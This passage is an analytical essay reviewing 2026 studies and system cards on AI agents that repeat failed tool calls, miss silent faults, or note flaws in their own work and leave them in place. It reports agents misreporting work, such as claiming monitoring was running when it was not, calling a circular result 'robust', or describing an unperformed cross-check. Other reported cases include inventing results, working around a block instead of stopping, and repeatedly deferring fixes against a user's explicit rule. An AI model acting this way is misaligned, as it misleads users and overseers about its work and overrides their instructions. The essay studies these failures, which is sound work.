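| Kept both but blocked failed calls | 42 | 8 | 12 |
| Used the description and the block | 33 | 7 | 4 |
| Deleted the failed step entirely | 33 | 80 | 67 |

The live runs do not show that the description works better than the prohibition. On matched tasks, the prohibition reduced repetition by 17 points, with an interval from a 44-point reduction to a 12-point increase. The description reduced it by 14 points, with an interval that also includes zero. Only the two versions with a block clearly reduced repetition. The prohibition was the only change that clearly increased the number of tasks solved, and Gumaan leaves the reason open. The runs used 24 tasks and one very small model, so they neither demonstrate nor rule out an effect of the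 prohibition on repetition.

The last row complicates the claim in the paper's title. Deleting the failed step led to 80% repeats, which is close to the maximum, since the first failure in a run can't be a repeat. The model repeated itself because, with greedy decoding, an identical transcript produces an identical call. So when the model made its own mistakes, keeping the call and the error led to far less repetition than removing them. The feedback backfired in the earlier measurements because the mistakes came from outside, and the model was unlikely to write them until it had read them. An agent's own failed call was already its most likely output. The record of the failure made that call less likely, either because of the error message or because almost any change to the transcript can change the next call.

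A robotics experiment suggests that a change in the transcript, whatever its content, may help an agent get out of a loop. In Zenkri and Brock's *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), an agent worked on a mechanical puzzle. When it failed to move a joint, nothing changed, so it received the same observation again. There were fewer action loops when observations were noisier, and more success when there were fewer loops. These are correlations, but they are what one would expect if identical inputs help keep an agent in a loop.

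One of Gumaan's runs also shows that a low repetition rate does not prove that an agent has corrected its mistake. The agent converted 88 kilometres to miles, then tried five times to save the result with the same call, which the harness could not parse. With the block in place, it kept the faulty call but added pieces of the error message as an extra argument, so the run contained no exact repeats. Like the search limit that stops the railway inquiry, a block changes the next action without requiring the agent to recognise a problem.

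### Larger models

Gumaan found that within a model family, the effect shrank as the models got larger. For SmolLM2, it fell from 23.9 nats in the smallest model to 13.9 in the largest. If the overall trend continued, the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan advises against relying on it. Larger models copied less in his tests, but they didn't make better use of the error message.

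Exact repetition is rare in some much larger models. Yang, Liu and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling*, ran coding agents on 30 bug-fixing tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the same call twice in a row only three times, and each time it switched to a different call without help. Qwen3-Coder-Plus never repeated a call consecutively. These models received the failed call and its error in much the same format as Gumaan's did. His conclusion that the problem lies in the harness and not in the model is therefore at best half right, because a better model can avoid copying the text that the harness supplies.

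Other capable models do repeat calls. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks in which an agent made the same call with the same arguments at least twice. When choosing one step at a time, Gemini-3-Flash did this in up to 45.5% of tasks, depending on the dataset. On one dataset, it did so in 66.9% of tasks when the search tool considered only its top result. GPT-5-mini reached 39.5% on that dataset with normal search but stayed at 3.2% or below on the other four. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B never exceeded 2.2%, although Otani and colleagues class them as the weaker planners. In one trace, Gemini-3-Flash searched for the occupations of the director John Schlesinger, received an error and ran exactly the same search again.

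The count includes repeats that did not follow an error, so it overstates how often agents repeat a failed call. The count also depends on the harness. When the agent had to write a complete plan and revise it only after a failure, Gemini-3-Flash's rate on the same dataset fell from 45.5% to 5.9%. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing out all the remaining steps may have drawn the model's attention back to the goal. But the harness also queried the model less often, so it had fewer opportunities to repeat a call.

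Size is a poor guide to whether a particular agent will loop. *SciAgentGym* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tool use, reports that weaker models often get stuck repeating calls. But Roig (2025) read 900 traces for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and found that a model with 400 billion parameters was only marginally better than one with 32 billion on some tasks. He attributes a third model's better reliability mainly to its later training.

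Larger models may also repeat an approach without repeating the exact call. Using a similarity measure, Yang and colleagues found 36 recurring stretches of work in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's unassisted runs. In 22 of these, the same pattern recurred later. Some of this repetition is ordinary work, since programmers also edit and test in cycles, which is partly why such loops are harder to recognise than a duplicated call.

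A reminder at the moment of repetition may work better than a standing prohibition, because the agent learns when the rule applies. In the main experiment by Yang and colleagues, agents made a substantive change after 62% to 91% of valid triggers for longer unproductive stretches, but they fixed about as many bugs as without help. Some agents in the pilot changed course unaided, so not all of these changes can be credited to the triggers.

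### Faults with and without an error message

An agent can respond to an error only if it notices that something is wrong. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested this by introducing faults into the tools that agents used in 24 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. The six models were a reasoning version and an ordinary version from each of the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families. Of the 1,920 trials, 384 had no introduced fault.

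Timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters produced explicit errors. A fourth kind of fault was silent: the call succeeded, but the harness changed the result, for instance by moving a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Another language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, judged from the agent's next remarks whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgements matched a human's in 86% of the cases both had labelled.

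Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a silent one (the hit rates), and in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked correctly (the false alarm rate). Subtracting the false alarm rate leaves 64.5 percentage points for explicit errors and 32.0 for silent ones. The agents could tell wrong values from right ones to some extent, but much less well than one would conclude from the 58.8% hit rate alone.

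Suppose 50 of 1,000 tool results in ordinary use are silently wrong. At these rates, an agent would flag 29 of the 50 wrong results and 255 of the 950 correct ones, so only about one flag in ten would be right.

The 58.8% combines errors that agents could have caught with others that they had no means of catching. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but a share price that is 30% too high may look ordinary. According to *SSCBench* (2026), a paper on evaluating such tests, later tool calls may contradict the wrong value in time, too late or not at all.

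Treating an explicit error as a problem also doesn't require recognising a failure pattern. When the first error arrives, there is no pattern yet, and the agent only has to read the message. Kraishan found three or more identical calls in a row in only 0.8% to 1.8% of trials with a fault. But a timeout in this experiment happened only once, so a single identical retry would have worked and ended the repetition. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about what these models do when a call keeps failing.

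The reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they act, flagged 9.3 points fewer faults than the ordinary models from the same families but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. This doesn't necessarily show that they adapted to faults without recognising them, because the measure counts any different call as a change of action, even when an agent overlooks a wrong value and moves on to the next step.

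Kraishan also added a written instruction asking the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. They caught 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it. He contrasts this with a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did help models detect silent errors. Those models were asked to judge a single result, while Kraishan's agents had to find the problem in the middle of other work. A general instruction to check may not help much if the agent doesn't know what to compare the result with.

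An external check can supply that comparison. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested a detector that checks each tool result against rules about what it should contain. It flagged about 46% of faults modelled on real incidents and 1.4% of results in clean test workflows. In the example of 1,000 results, it would flag 23 of the 50 wrong ones and 13 correct ones, so nearly two flags in three would be right. This shows how much a low false alarm rate helps, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different faults.

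The detector caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 where the wrong information was in plausible text. Finishing the task also doesn't show that the data were sound. Corrupted values carried over into later steps in about a fifth of the runs where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those runs still passed.

### When the world has changed since the last look

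A result can also become outdated after the agent has read it. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest flight, but the price rises before booking it. Rereading the transcript won't reveal the problem, because every entry was correct when it arrived, so the agent has to check the prices again.

Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *STT-Arena*, built 227 tasks in which such changes interrupt a plan. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model they tested, succeeded in 35.4% of them. All four models they compared did better when the researchers removed the changes. They describe a common pattern in the failed runs, which they call stale-state execution, where the agent keeps to its old plan and makes the same calls with similar arguments. In one case, the agent kept retrying a route that had become blocked.

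Hui and colleagues do not report how often this happened, and the 35.4% doesn't measure it. Agents also failed because they misunderstood the change, or adapted but never checked the outcome. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lists a similar category of failure, which includes typing into the wrong page and issuing follow-up commands after an earlier command has failed.

Hui and colleagues suggest that models commit too strongly to their initial reasoning. That resembles sunk-cost continuation, but a model copying from its transcript would behave the same way, since the transcript contains the old plan and the calls that used to work. An agent may also assume that nothing has changed, because that assumption is usually true and avoids an extra call.

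Training can reduce the wasted calls. Hui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on example runs they had edited to remove blind retries and add fresh checks of the environment after a change. It averaged 15.3 calls per task, compared with 32.7 for a model trained on the original runs, and its success rate was slightly higher (25.1% against 23.1%). The edits also targeted misdiagnosis and missing final checks, so the drop in calls can't all be attributed to fixing stale plans.

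## Flaws that agents write down and leave in place

An agent that keeps retrying a blocked route may not have noticed that the route is blocked. In other runs, the agent correctly describes a problem and then carries on as before. In Nelson and Narens's terms, monitoring has succeeded but control has failed. Automated research offers many examples because research agents often have to review their own reports before delivering them.

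### An audit of 800 research runs

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 published scientific papers into tasks for agents. Each task described the earlier research and an unresolved puzzle but withheld the paper's answer. Eight agents, each with a different model, attempted every task once. They had to form a hypothesis, search the literature, run experiments, analyse the results, write a report and review it. Each attempt took 92 steps on average.

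The researchers sorted the failures into 45 patterns. The most frequent was "uncorrected self-awareness", which they define as "Identifying severe flaws during review but failing to fix them before delivery". It appeared in 660 of the 800 runs, or 82.5%.

In one of these runs, Claude Opus 4.8 calculated how strongly a chemical reaction favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It found an energy difference of about 2.0 kilocalories per mole, while a control version of the calculation gave exactly zero. In its review, the agent noted that its sampling method had produced identical sets of arrangements for both forms in the control, which guaranteed the zero and made the comparison "partly circular". It added that individual estimates varied by about 9 kilocalories per mole, more than four times the reported effect, and that one had the wrong sign. Its final conclusion still called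 the 2.0 figure "robust" and relied on the comparison, and an automatic grader gave the run full marks.

Fei and colleagues distinguish this pattern from "failure to gate critical flaws", which means "missing fatal logic errors or code bugs during final validation". They found such failures in 502 runs (62.8%). For example, an agent built on MiniMax-M3 counted a factor twice in a statistical formula and so reported that a study had 23% power, when the standard method gives 8% to 14%. Its review missed the mistake and praised the power analysis as the paper's strongest contribution.

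The MiniMax agent failed at recognition, and a sharper reviewer might have helped it. The chemistry agent already had a correct review but did not act on it, so its failure was one of control. The counts for the two kinds of failure add up to 1,162 across 800 runs, so at least 362 runs must have had both a serious flaw that the agent noticed and left in place and another that it missed.

### How much the 82.5% can support

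Because 800 such runs were too many to read by hand, another agent, built on Claude Opus 5, did most of the labelling. It had access to each run's logs, code, data and report, and could rerun calculations. It first wrote a free-form analysis of everything that had gone wrong, and a second pass assigned each problem to one of the 45 patterns or to none.

Three human experts labelled 50 of the runs for comparison. Their agreement with each other was 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's agreement with the experts was 0.75 for individual patterns. That is respectable, but it is an average over all 45 patterns, and Fei and colleagues are less confident about those that require a judgement about the agent's reasoning, including uncorrected self-awareness.

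The judge was also strongly encouraged to find this failure. It was instructed to flag any agent that names its own defect and then delivers the finding unchanged, and not to be impressed that the agent had named it. A checking program rejected analyses that listed too few problems (the minimum was three for the review stage) and required at least five more in the next attempt. A judge under these rules may well count a minor reservation as a severe flaw. The true rate could be much lower than 82.5% and still be high.

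The 82.5% can't be read as the chance that an agent will leave a flaw it has noticed, because the audit counts runs with at least one flaw that the agent noted and left, but not the flaws that agents noted and fixed. An agent that found ten serious problems and fixed nine would count the same as one that found a single problem and left it.

It also does not measure the unprompted recognition that the railway search would need. Agents had to submit a record with one field for the study's weakest point and another for what would change their minds. They therefore had to look for a weakness, at a set moment, with the finished report in front of them. But their criticisms were usually sound, and the judge confirmed only three cases in which a review invented a flaw.

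Uncorrected self-awareness was among the ten most frequent patterns for seven of the eight models. Total failures per model ranged from 1,396 for Opus 4.8 to 1,818 for Qwen3.7-Max, or about 14 to 18 per run. The models differed far more in how often they invented results. Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 each did so in 3 of their 100 runs, compared with 36 for Qwen3.7-Max.

Fei and colleagues infer from the similar profiles that the fault lies in the models, not the harnesses, but their design can't support this because no model ran in more than one harness, six of the eight ran in Claude Code, and all of them followed the same six stages. If a final review with no required revision encourages agents to leave flaws in place, it would have done so in every run.

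### A stockroom with hidden problems

The audit can't measure how much an agent loses by not acting on its review, because nobody knows how much better the report would otherwise have been. Deb and Krishnan (2026), in *STOCKTAKE*, built a simulation in which every decision has a cost. The agent manages stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Each week it reads a dashboard, may place an order, and must write a rationale for its decision. Shipping a unit by sea costs about $4 and takes three weeks or more, while air freight costs $15 and takes one week. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week.

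Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, batch quality, and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only indirect signs of these factors, and some are misleading. The supplier's scorecard is one grade better than the supplier's true health. When ship counts at the canal collapse, the first week looks the same whether the closure is real or a false alarm.

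A random seed fixes all these events before the run starts, and the agent's actions can't change them. This lets Deb and Krishnan run different policies through the same 26 weeks and compare the bills.

Their lower reference is a simple rule that tops up stock to a fixed level each week and ignores every symptom. Their upper reference tracks the probability of each hidden state, using Bayes' rule to update it from the same dashboard that the agent reads. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short menu of actions against them and takes the cheapest. The skill score places the agent between the two:

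skill = (*C*floor − *C*agent) / (*C*floor − *C*ref)

Here *C* is the total cost for the simple rule (floor), the agent and the upper reference. On one seed, the simple rule cost $9,101, the upper reference averaged $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539, so Sonnet's score is 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. A score of 1 means the agent matched the upper reference, and a negative score means it would have spent less by ignoring the symptoms.

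The upper reference must not have access to the hidden states, or the score will combine what an agent didn't know with what it knew but didn't act on. Suppose a policy with privileged information had handled the same seed for $6,000 (an invented figure). Sonnet 5 would then appear to have wasted $2,539, but $932 of that would be the gap between the privileged policy and the best that Deb and Krishnan's reference could do with the dashboard. For example, an agent that diverts its ships during a false alarm at the canal may have made a sensible choice on its evidence, yet it would look worse than a policy that knew the alarm was false.

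Removing that $932 still leaves $1,607, some of which could come from the agent misreading the dashboard. Deb and Krishnan therefore measured the agent's stated beliefs separately. A small language model, GPT-5-mini, read each weekly rationale and listed the factors the agent described as current problems. *Detection lag* is the number of weeks between the start of a hidden problem and the first rationale in which the agent names it. The *knowing-doing rate* is the share of correctly diagnosed problem weeks in which stock still ran out, so a high rate is bad.

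| Model | Problems named (%) | Detection lag (weeks) | Skill score | Seeds on which it beat the simple rule | Knowing-doing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87 | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84 | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26 |

All four models named most problems within a week, but their costs differed widely. Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro named problems slightly faster than the other two but did worse on average than a rule that doesn't use symptoms. Each model had only one run per seed, but the differences in skill are probably too large to be noise.

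The knowing-doing rate is harder to interpret. Every model ran out of stock more often in problem weeks it had diagnosed than in those it had missed (34% against 19% for Sonnet 5), presumably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. A shortage may also result from an order the agent failed to place weeks earlier. The rate also doesn't measure overspending. An agent that responds to every symptom with expensive air freight will rarely run out of stock, which may be why Grok 4.5 has both the lowest rate and a negative skill score. Deb and Krishnan therefore advise against ranking models by their knowing-doing rate.

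### Acting on a diagnosis, but badly

Two of the runs show how a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad decision. In week 16, Sonnet 5 noticed that the port was becoming congested and skipped its next sea order to wait for conditions to ease. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks. It again ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units were already on the way, although the congestion it had diagnosed was delaying them. The upper reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

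DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly diagnosed a canal closure that lasted two weeks, but it fixed its freight rate for four weeks and flew in stock. It also ordered 80 more units by sea, although demand was about 20 units a week and it already had 117 in transit. Its skill score for that run was −1.45.

Unlike the chemistry agent, neither agent ignored its own diagnosis. Sonnet 5 stopped ordering *because* the port was congested. It showed control in the sense that it responded to a problem it had recognised, but it chose the wrong response, apparently because it misjudged how long the congestion would last or what it meant for the units at sea. Those are arguably errors of inference. The grader checked only whether the agents named the problem correctly, which does not show that they could predict its consequences.

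The upper reference also had an advantage in such predictions because it used the true odds built into the simulation, such as the 85% chance that a congested port stays congested for another week. The agents received only a description in words and had to guess how long such conditions last. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference, but it accounts for part of the gap in skill, so their conclusion that the shortfall lies mainly in acting is too strong.

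The detection figures also lack a false alarm rate. If Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected problems sooner partly because they often named problems that did not exist, this might also explain why they overpaid for protection. The false alarm rate would be difficult to measure, because another grader's list of factors exactly matched GPT-5-mini's in only 43% of the weeks sampled. The two graders agreed 89% of the time about which real problems a rationale had named.

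Some of the apparent inaction may have been sensible. GPT-5.4 never ordered a batch inspection on 63% of the seeds with serious quality problems, even though its rationales mentioned the problems, and Deb and Krishnan treat this as a failure to use the available tools. But an inspection costs $40 and recovers about 70% of defective units, and in a bad spell about 6% of units are defective. Inspecting a batch of 20 would therefore save 0.84 units on average. Each unit saved avoids $15 in rework and at most $20 in lost sales, so the inspection would recover at most about $29, less than its price. GPT-5.4 had the best skill score of the four, and declining to inspect small batches may have helped it.

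### The bandit experiments

The phrase "knowing-doing gap" predates STOCKTAKE. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) traces it to two 2024 studies of models playing games, one by Paglieri and colleagues and the other by Ruoss and colleagues. In those studies, models could describe a task or the consequences of a move but couldn't use that knowledge to play well.

Schmied and colleagues measured the gap in a much simpler setting, the multi-armed bandit. The model has 50 button presses to collect as much reward as it can. The buttons have different average rewards, and the reward from each press varies randomly. A standard solution, the upper confidence bound algorithm, scores each button by adding its average reward so far to a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often. The player then presses the button with the highest score, so untried buttons also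 get pressed.

The researchers told Google's Gemma2 27B to write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its rationales. Even when it did, it pressed the button its calculation favoured only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. The paper's introduction gives 64% instead of 58%, but the conclusion is the same.

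This is better evidence of a failure to act than anything in STOCKTAKE, because the correct action follows directly from a number the model has just written down, with no further forecast to get wrong. Copying, which causes some repeated tool calls, doesn't fully explain the failure either. The smallest Gemma2 model, with 2 billion parameters, tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, but the 27-billion version largely didn't, and instead preferred buttons that had already given high rewards. These models are small by current standards, so a 2026 model may not show a gap of the same size.

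### Errors that agents do correct

Agents often fix their own mistakes when they operate a computer. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several desktop applications. Two language models proposed labels for the errors, and three researchers checked every label. An error counted as recovered if the agent removed it, or found a valid way round it, without outside help.

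The agents recovered from 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%. On the desktop tasks, the rate was 45.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60.9% for Kimi K2.5 and 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the tasks where all three made errors, Claude 3.7 Sonnet still recovered less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (43.8% against 64.4%), so harder tasks alone don't explain its lower rate. On a separate set of web tasks, an agent using GPT-5 recovered from 32.8% of its errors.

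Recovery took a median of two steps on the desktop tasks and three on the web tasks, although the slowest took 78. When a desktop agent visibly recognised an error and went on to fix it, the fix came within two further steps in 73.3% of cases. That figure excludes errors that agents recognised but never fixed, so it doesn't measure how often recognition leads to a repair.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, about a quarter, the researchers found no point at which the agent recognised the error. For example, an agent might flip between two product pages without learning anything new, then buy the right product without mentioning the wasted steps.

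It is less clear whether recovering from one error helps an agent recover from later ones. Duan and colleagues paired each recovered error with every later error in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what they learned the first time. But an error type that an agent has already recovered from is likely to be an easy one for that agent, so it might recover often the second time even if it had learned nothing. A fair test would need to compare the agent with one that meets the same error for the first time.

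Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks on which they recovered from every error, compared with 18.0% when they recovered from only some errors and 20.6% when they recovered from none. This could be because both full recovery and success are more likely on easier tasks, but the low figure for partial recovery suggests that one remaining error is often enough to make an agent fail the task.

These results seem to contradict the audit, partly because the researchers counted different things. Duan and colleagues report a share of errors, while the audit reports the share of runs with at least one uncorrected flaw. An agent that makes many errors can fix most of them and still leave at least one in nearly every run.

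Whether an agent fixes an error probably also depends on the kind of error. In one of the web runs, an agent looking for a flight typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar instead of the search form. It noticed the wrong page at the next step and had to return to the airline's site to continue. A circular control in a chemistry calculation, by contrast, doesn't prevent an agent from writing its report. If agents mainly fix errors that block their next step, they would do well on forms and badly on research, but no experiment here has compared the two kinds of error in the same agent.

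### Why a note may change nothing

Agents may leave flaws in place because they have run out of time or tokens by the time they write their reviews. Fei and colleagues gave every run a fixed budget but did not check whether failures were related to the budget remaining, so this explanation is untested. It could account for experiments that agents never reran, but it is a poor explanation for the chemistry conclusion, because removing the word "robust" and adding that the control could only have been zero would have taken one sentence.

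In another run in the audit, an agent claimed that a simple model predicted a building's heating and cooling load with 22.4% less error than a neural network. Its review called the finding "uninterpretable" because the neural network had almost certainly failed to train, but the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure. Rewriting the abstract would have taken little effort, unlike retraining the network.

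A limited budget can also make it reasonable to leave a known flaw alone. One agent's final score was the average of its scores on six sub-problems. It correctly identified a score of −12.1 as its main problem, tried once to improve it and failed, then spent its remaining effort raising another score from 0.38 to 0.79. Fei and colleagues call this misallocated effort, because raising the worst score from −12.1 to −11.7 would have improved the average about as much. But the agent had concluded that a shortage of data limited progress on that sub-problem. Under the stopping rule for searches, moving on was correct if that conclusion was right, and the audit doesn't establish that it was wrong.

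Training may have taught models to put finishing a task ahead of doing it soundly. The chemistry run received full marks despite its contradiction, and a training reward that overlooked such flaws could give an agent no reason to fix them. In another run, an agent also received a perfect score after describing a cross-check it had never performed. However, both grades were given after the fact, and neither study compared models trained with and without such rewards.

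Schmied and colleagues tested whether a different reward can get models to act better. They trained the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma2 on the rewards that their button presses earned, and both collected more. Adding a bonus for pressing untried buttons raised the share of buttons the model tried from about 50% to 70%. These results support the idea that the gap between knowing and doing depends on what training rewards, but only indirectly, because the researchers measured that gap in detail in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train this way.

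The agent may also have meant the note as disclosure from the start. Human researchers list limitations that they don't intend to fix, and an agent that fills in a field for the weakest point has completed the form as required. Similarly, a coding agent can explain a mistake to its user without changing what it does next. Disclosure helps someone who reads the whole report, but does little for a reader who stops at an abstract that the review has already undermined. It would be easy to test this explanation by giving half the agents a field for weaknesses and instructing the other half to correct each weakness or withdraw the affected claim, but none of these studies did so.

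The connection between belief and action may be weak inside the model itself, one of the three possibilities van Duijn and colleagues raised. Deb and Krishnan cite a 2026 study of tool use by Cheng and colleagues, who could read from a model's internal activity both whether it judged a tool necessary and whether it was going to use one. The two signals diverged in the later layers of the network. This is direct evidence of a gap between belief and action, though it comes from single decisions about tools rather than long runs.

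The explanation with the best experimental support is that nothing in the harness turns the agent's note about a flaw into an action. In the study by Cao and colleagues, confidence ratings seem to have helped once a harness acted on them. Schmied and colleagues had a similar result with Gemma2 27B, which came close to the standard algorithm when they made it try every button once before choosing freely. The model could use the information well enough once an outside rule made it collect that information.

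Nobody has run that test on written reviews. Fei and colleagues propose that the harness reject a report until the agent has changed either the result or the claim, and a repair loop at a checkpoint could do the same earlier in a run. Such a rule would produce more revisions, but it would also create more work for an agent that reviewed itself honestly, and the agent could satisfy the rule by describing its flaws more mildly. An experiment would therefore have to check the reviews as well as the reports, ideally on runs where the researchers had planted a flaw of known severity.

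## Coding agents that explain their mistake and repeat it

People working with a coding agent often notice a problem before it does. When they complain, the agent may explain exactly what it did wrong and soon do it again. Most of the evidence for this comes from accounts by users and developers rather than from experiments. These accounts can show that it happens in real work and in what order events occurred, but not how often it happens, because people have little reason to write about sessions in which one complaint was enough.

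### A month of postponed repairs

In a 2026 article for the technology publisher O'Reilly, a developer describes using one agent, in Anthropic's Claude Cowork, to plan releases of an open-source bug-finding tool, and a second agent to carry out the first agent's instructions. The project had no deadline, and the developer had told the planning agent to fix every problem in the current release. The agent kept proposing to move some of the problems to a later release that nobody had planned.

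One of these messages listed problems that the agent considered acceptable to defer and quoted the developer's rule against deferring anything, so the agent still had access to the rule. The message only presented deferral as an option, and it recommended fixing three of the problems immediately. In another case, the agent said it would defer two problems unless the developer wanted them fixed now, but it recorded both as deferred in the same response.

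The agent had started to call postponed work "carry-forward". When the developer asked what this meant, it accurately answered that it had been "inventing a phantom future release to defer work into". Within a day it deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The developer objected, and the agent admitted that it had done the same thing again. The next morning it proposed releasing the software with seven known bugs and cited the rule against deferral, apparently because it would document the bugs instead of dropping them silently. When the developer asked why it wouldn't just fix them, the agent agreed that it had fallen "back into the carry-forward pattern".

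The developer later had Claude Cowork search about six weeks of chat history for such proposals. It found more than a dozen, including five made while the rule was in the conversation. Nobody counted how often the agent simply fixed the leftover work, so the rate is unknown.

The second agent worked without access to the first agent's conversation and offered similar choices. It once listed deferral as one of three options while noting that the rule permitted only the other two. This is some evidence that the behaviour did not come from the momentum of one long conversation. But the planning agent wrote the second agent's instructions and may have passed on its own framing, and both agents ran on Anthropic's models. Postponing minor bugs is also ordinary software practice, so a model could easily have learned to suggest it by default.

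The developer eventually treated deferral as part of a broader tendency to end every response with more work waiting, called "continuation pressure". The label covers both closing a release too early and never stopping, so it is hard to think of behaviour that would be evidence against it.

The developer banned closing offers such as "want me to..." but replaced the ban in less than a day, expecting the agent to reword the offers. The new instruction described a finished response as one with the work done and no further action queued. The old endings did not return over hundreds of turns. The developer cautions that the tendency had already appeared in another form elsewhere, and that some of the improvement may have come from learning to steer around it. Still, it is easier for an agent to follow an instruction about how to end a response than to act on the knowledge that it has a habit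 of deferring things.

### A summary taken for a briefing

Sometimes an agent can explain a concept correctly but lacks the information to tell whether it applies. Compaction is a clear example, though it isn't a failure pattern. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a transcript grows too long, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary. An agent that can describe this process may still fail to recognise that it has happened.

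In *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself*, a post on a University of Texas mathematics blog, Waites (2026) describes testing a new compaction program. He set the threshold to zero so that a single message would trigger compaction, and the logs showed that the program reduced 3,404 tokens to 541. He then asked the agent whether it had experienced compaction. The agent explained the process accurately but said that compaction hadn't happened yet.

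Waites asked the agent whether its context contained a summary. It said yes and described the contents. When he asked how the summary had got there, the agent said the system had supplied it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. When he pressed further, it insisted that the summary was "not evidence that compaction has occurred".

The agent could not have observed the compaction. As Waites points out, that would require a memory of having no summary followed by a memory of having one, and compaction had deleted the first. But it could have reasoned from the summary to its probable cause. Suppose that 10% of conversations have gone through compaction, which always leaves a summary, and that 2% of the others begin with a summary from elsewhere. The chance that a conversation with a summary has gone through compaction is then

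0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02) = 0.85

If 20% of the other conversations begin with a supplied summary, the chance falls to 36%. These figures are invented, but in both cases the summary raises the chance of compaction above the initial 10%, so the agent was wrong to say that the summary wasn't evidence.

A confident yes would not have been justified either. Harnesses normally compact long conversations, and the sample program in Waites's post does so once the input exceeds 150,000 tokens. It would be unusual for such a system to summarise one short exchange, so the agent had some reason to think the summary was a briefing. Its best answer was that it couldn't tell, but that the summary might well have come from compaction.

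Waites then added a line to the agent's context stating how many times compaction had occurred. With the same model and prompts, the agent answered correctly and cited the counter. This shows that the missing count was enough to explain the error, but not that the agent's recognition improved, since it only had to read off the answer. A reminder of what compaction is would not have helped, because the agent already knew. The planning agent, by contrast, had the relevant rule in its context and still proposed deferral.

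### Failures in Anthropic's own sessions

With each new model, Anthropic publishes a system card describing the model's tests and known problems. Some of these cards include failures from its staff's everyday work. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 draws on about 5,600 sessions in which people flagged problems by hand. It names four recurring patterns: inventing details, ignoring or forgetting an instruction, stating an easily checked guess as fact, and repeating a behaviour despite a correction. The card doesn't give the number of sessions for each pattern, but three of its five examples are labelled as ignoring a correction.

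In one of these, a user asked Opus 4.8 to watch several proposed code changes and fix any failures in their automated tests. The agent kept reporting that it was watching them, but the user kept finding failures first. After one complaint, the agent explained that it had started helper agents that quit after a single check, and that it had assumed they were working because they had started. It added that it already had a note in its memory about exactly this mistake.

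The agent then took over the monitoring, but its checks read the wrong source and missed more failures. Later, its scheduled checks lapsed while the user was discussing another subject, but the agent kept reporting that monitoring was running. More than a thousand turns after the explanation, the user asked whether it was really watching, and it admitted that it was not.

These were three different technical faults, and the agent seems to have repaired each one after diagnosing it. But it kept announcing that monitoring was running without confirming it. Checking before each update would have exposed both the dead helpers and the lapsed schedule.

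Another user explained to Opus 4.8 that a certain function couldn't find a customer's permissions because it needed the list of permissions as its input. The agent agreed, but suggested the function again. When the user objected again, it admitted that it kept "waving at" the function "as if it's the answer", then used the function as its reference point again on its next turn. Each correction had put the function's name back into the transcript. In Gumaan's experiments, the text of a failed call made small models more likely to write that call again. Something similar may have happened here, but one session isn't enough to tell.

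Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, reports some frequencies from 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version. Claude searched the transcripts, using one prompt to find unambiguous problems that seemed fixable and another to find mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Anthropic then grouped the results and published an example from each of five groups.

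| Group of problems | Size of group, from 886 uses |
|---|---|
| Stated an unverified guess as fact | 41 |
| Reported work as done or verified when it wasn't | 16 |
| Worked around a block instead of stopping | 9 |
| Ignored an explicit instruction or required step | 4 |
| Invented details it had never observed | 3 |

The largest group is about one problem per 22 uses. The counts depend on what Claude noticed, and a model may miss the same things when reading a transcript that it misses while working. One of the card's six labels is for corrections that fail, but none of the five published examples has that label. So neither card gives a rate for the behaviour the O'Reilly developer complained about.

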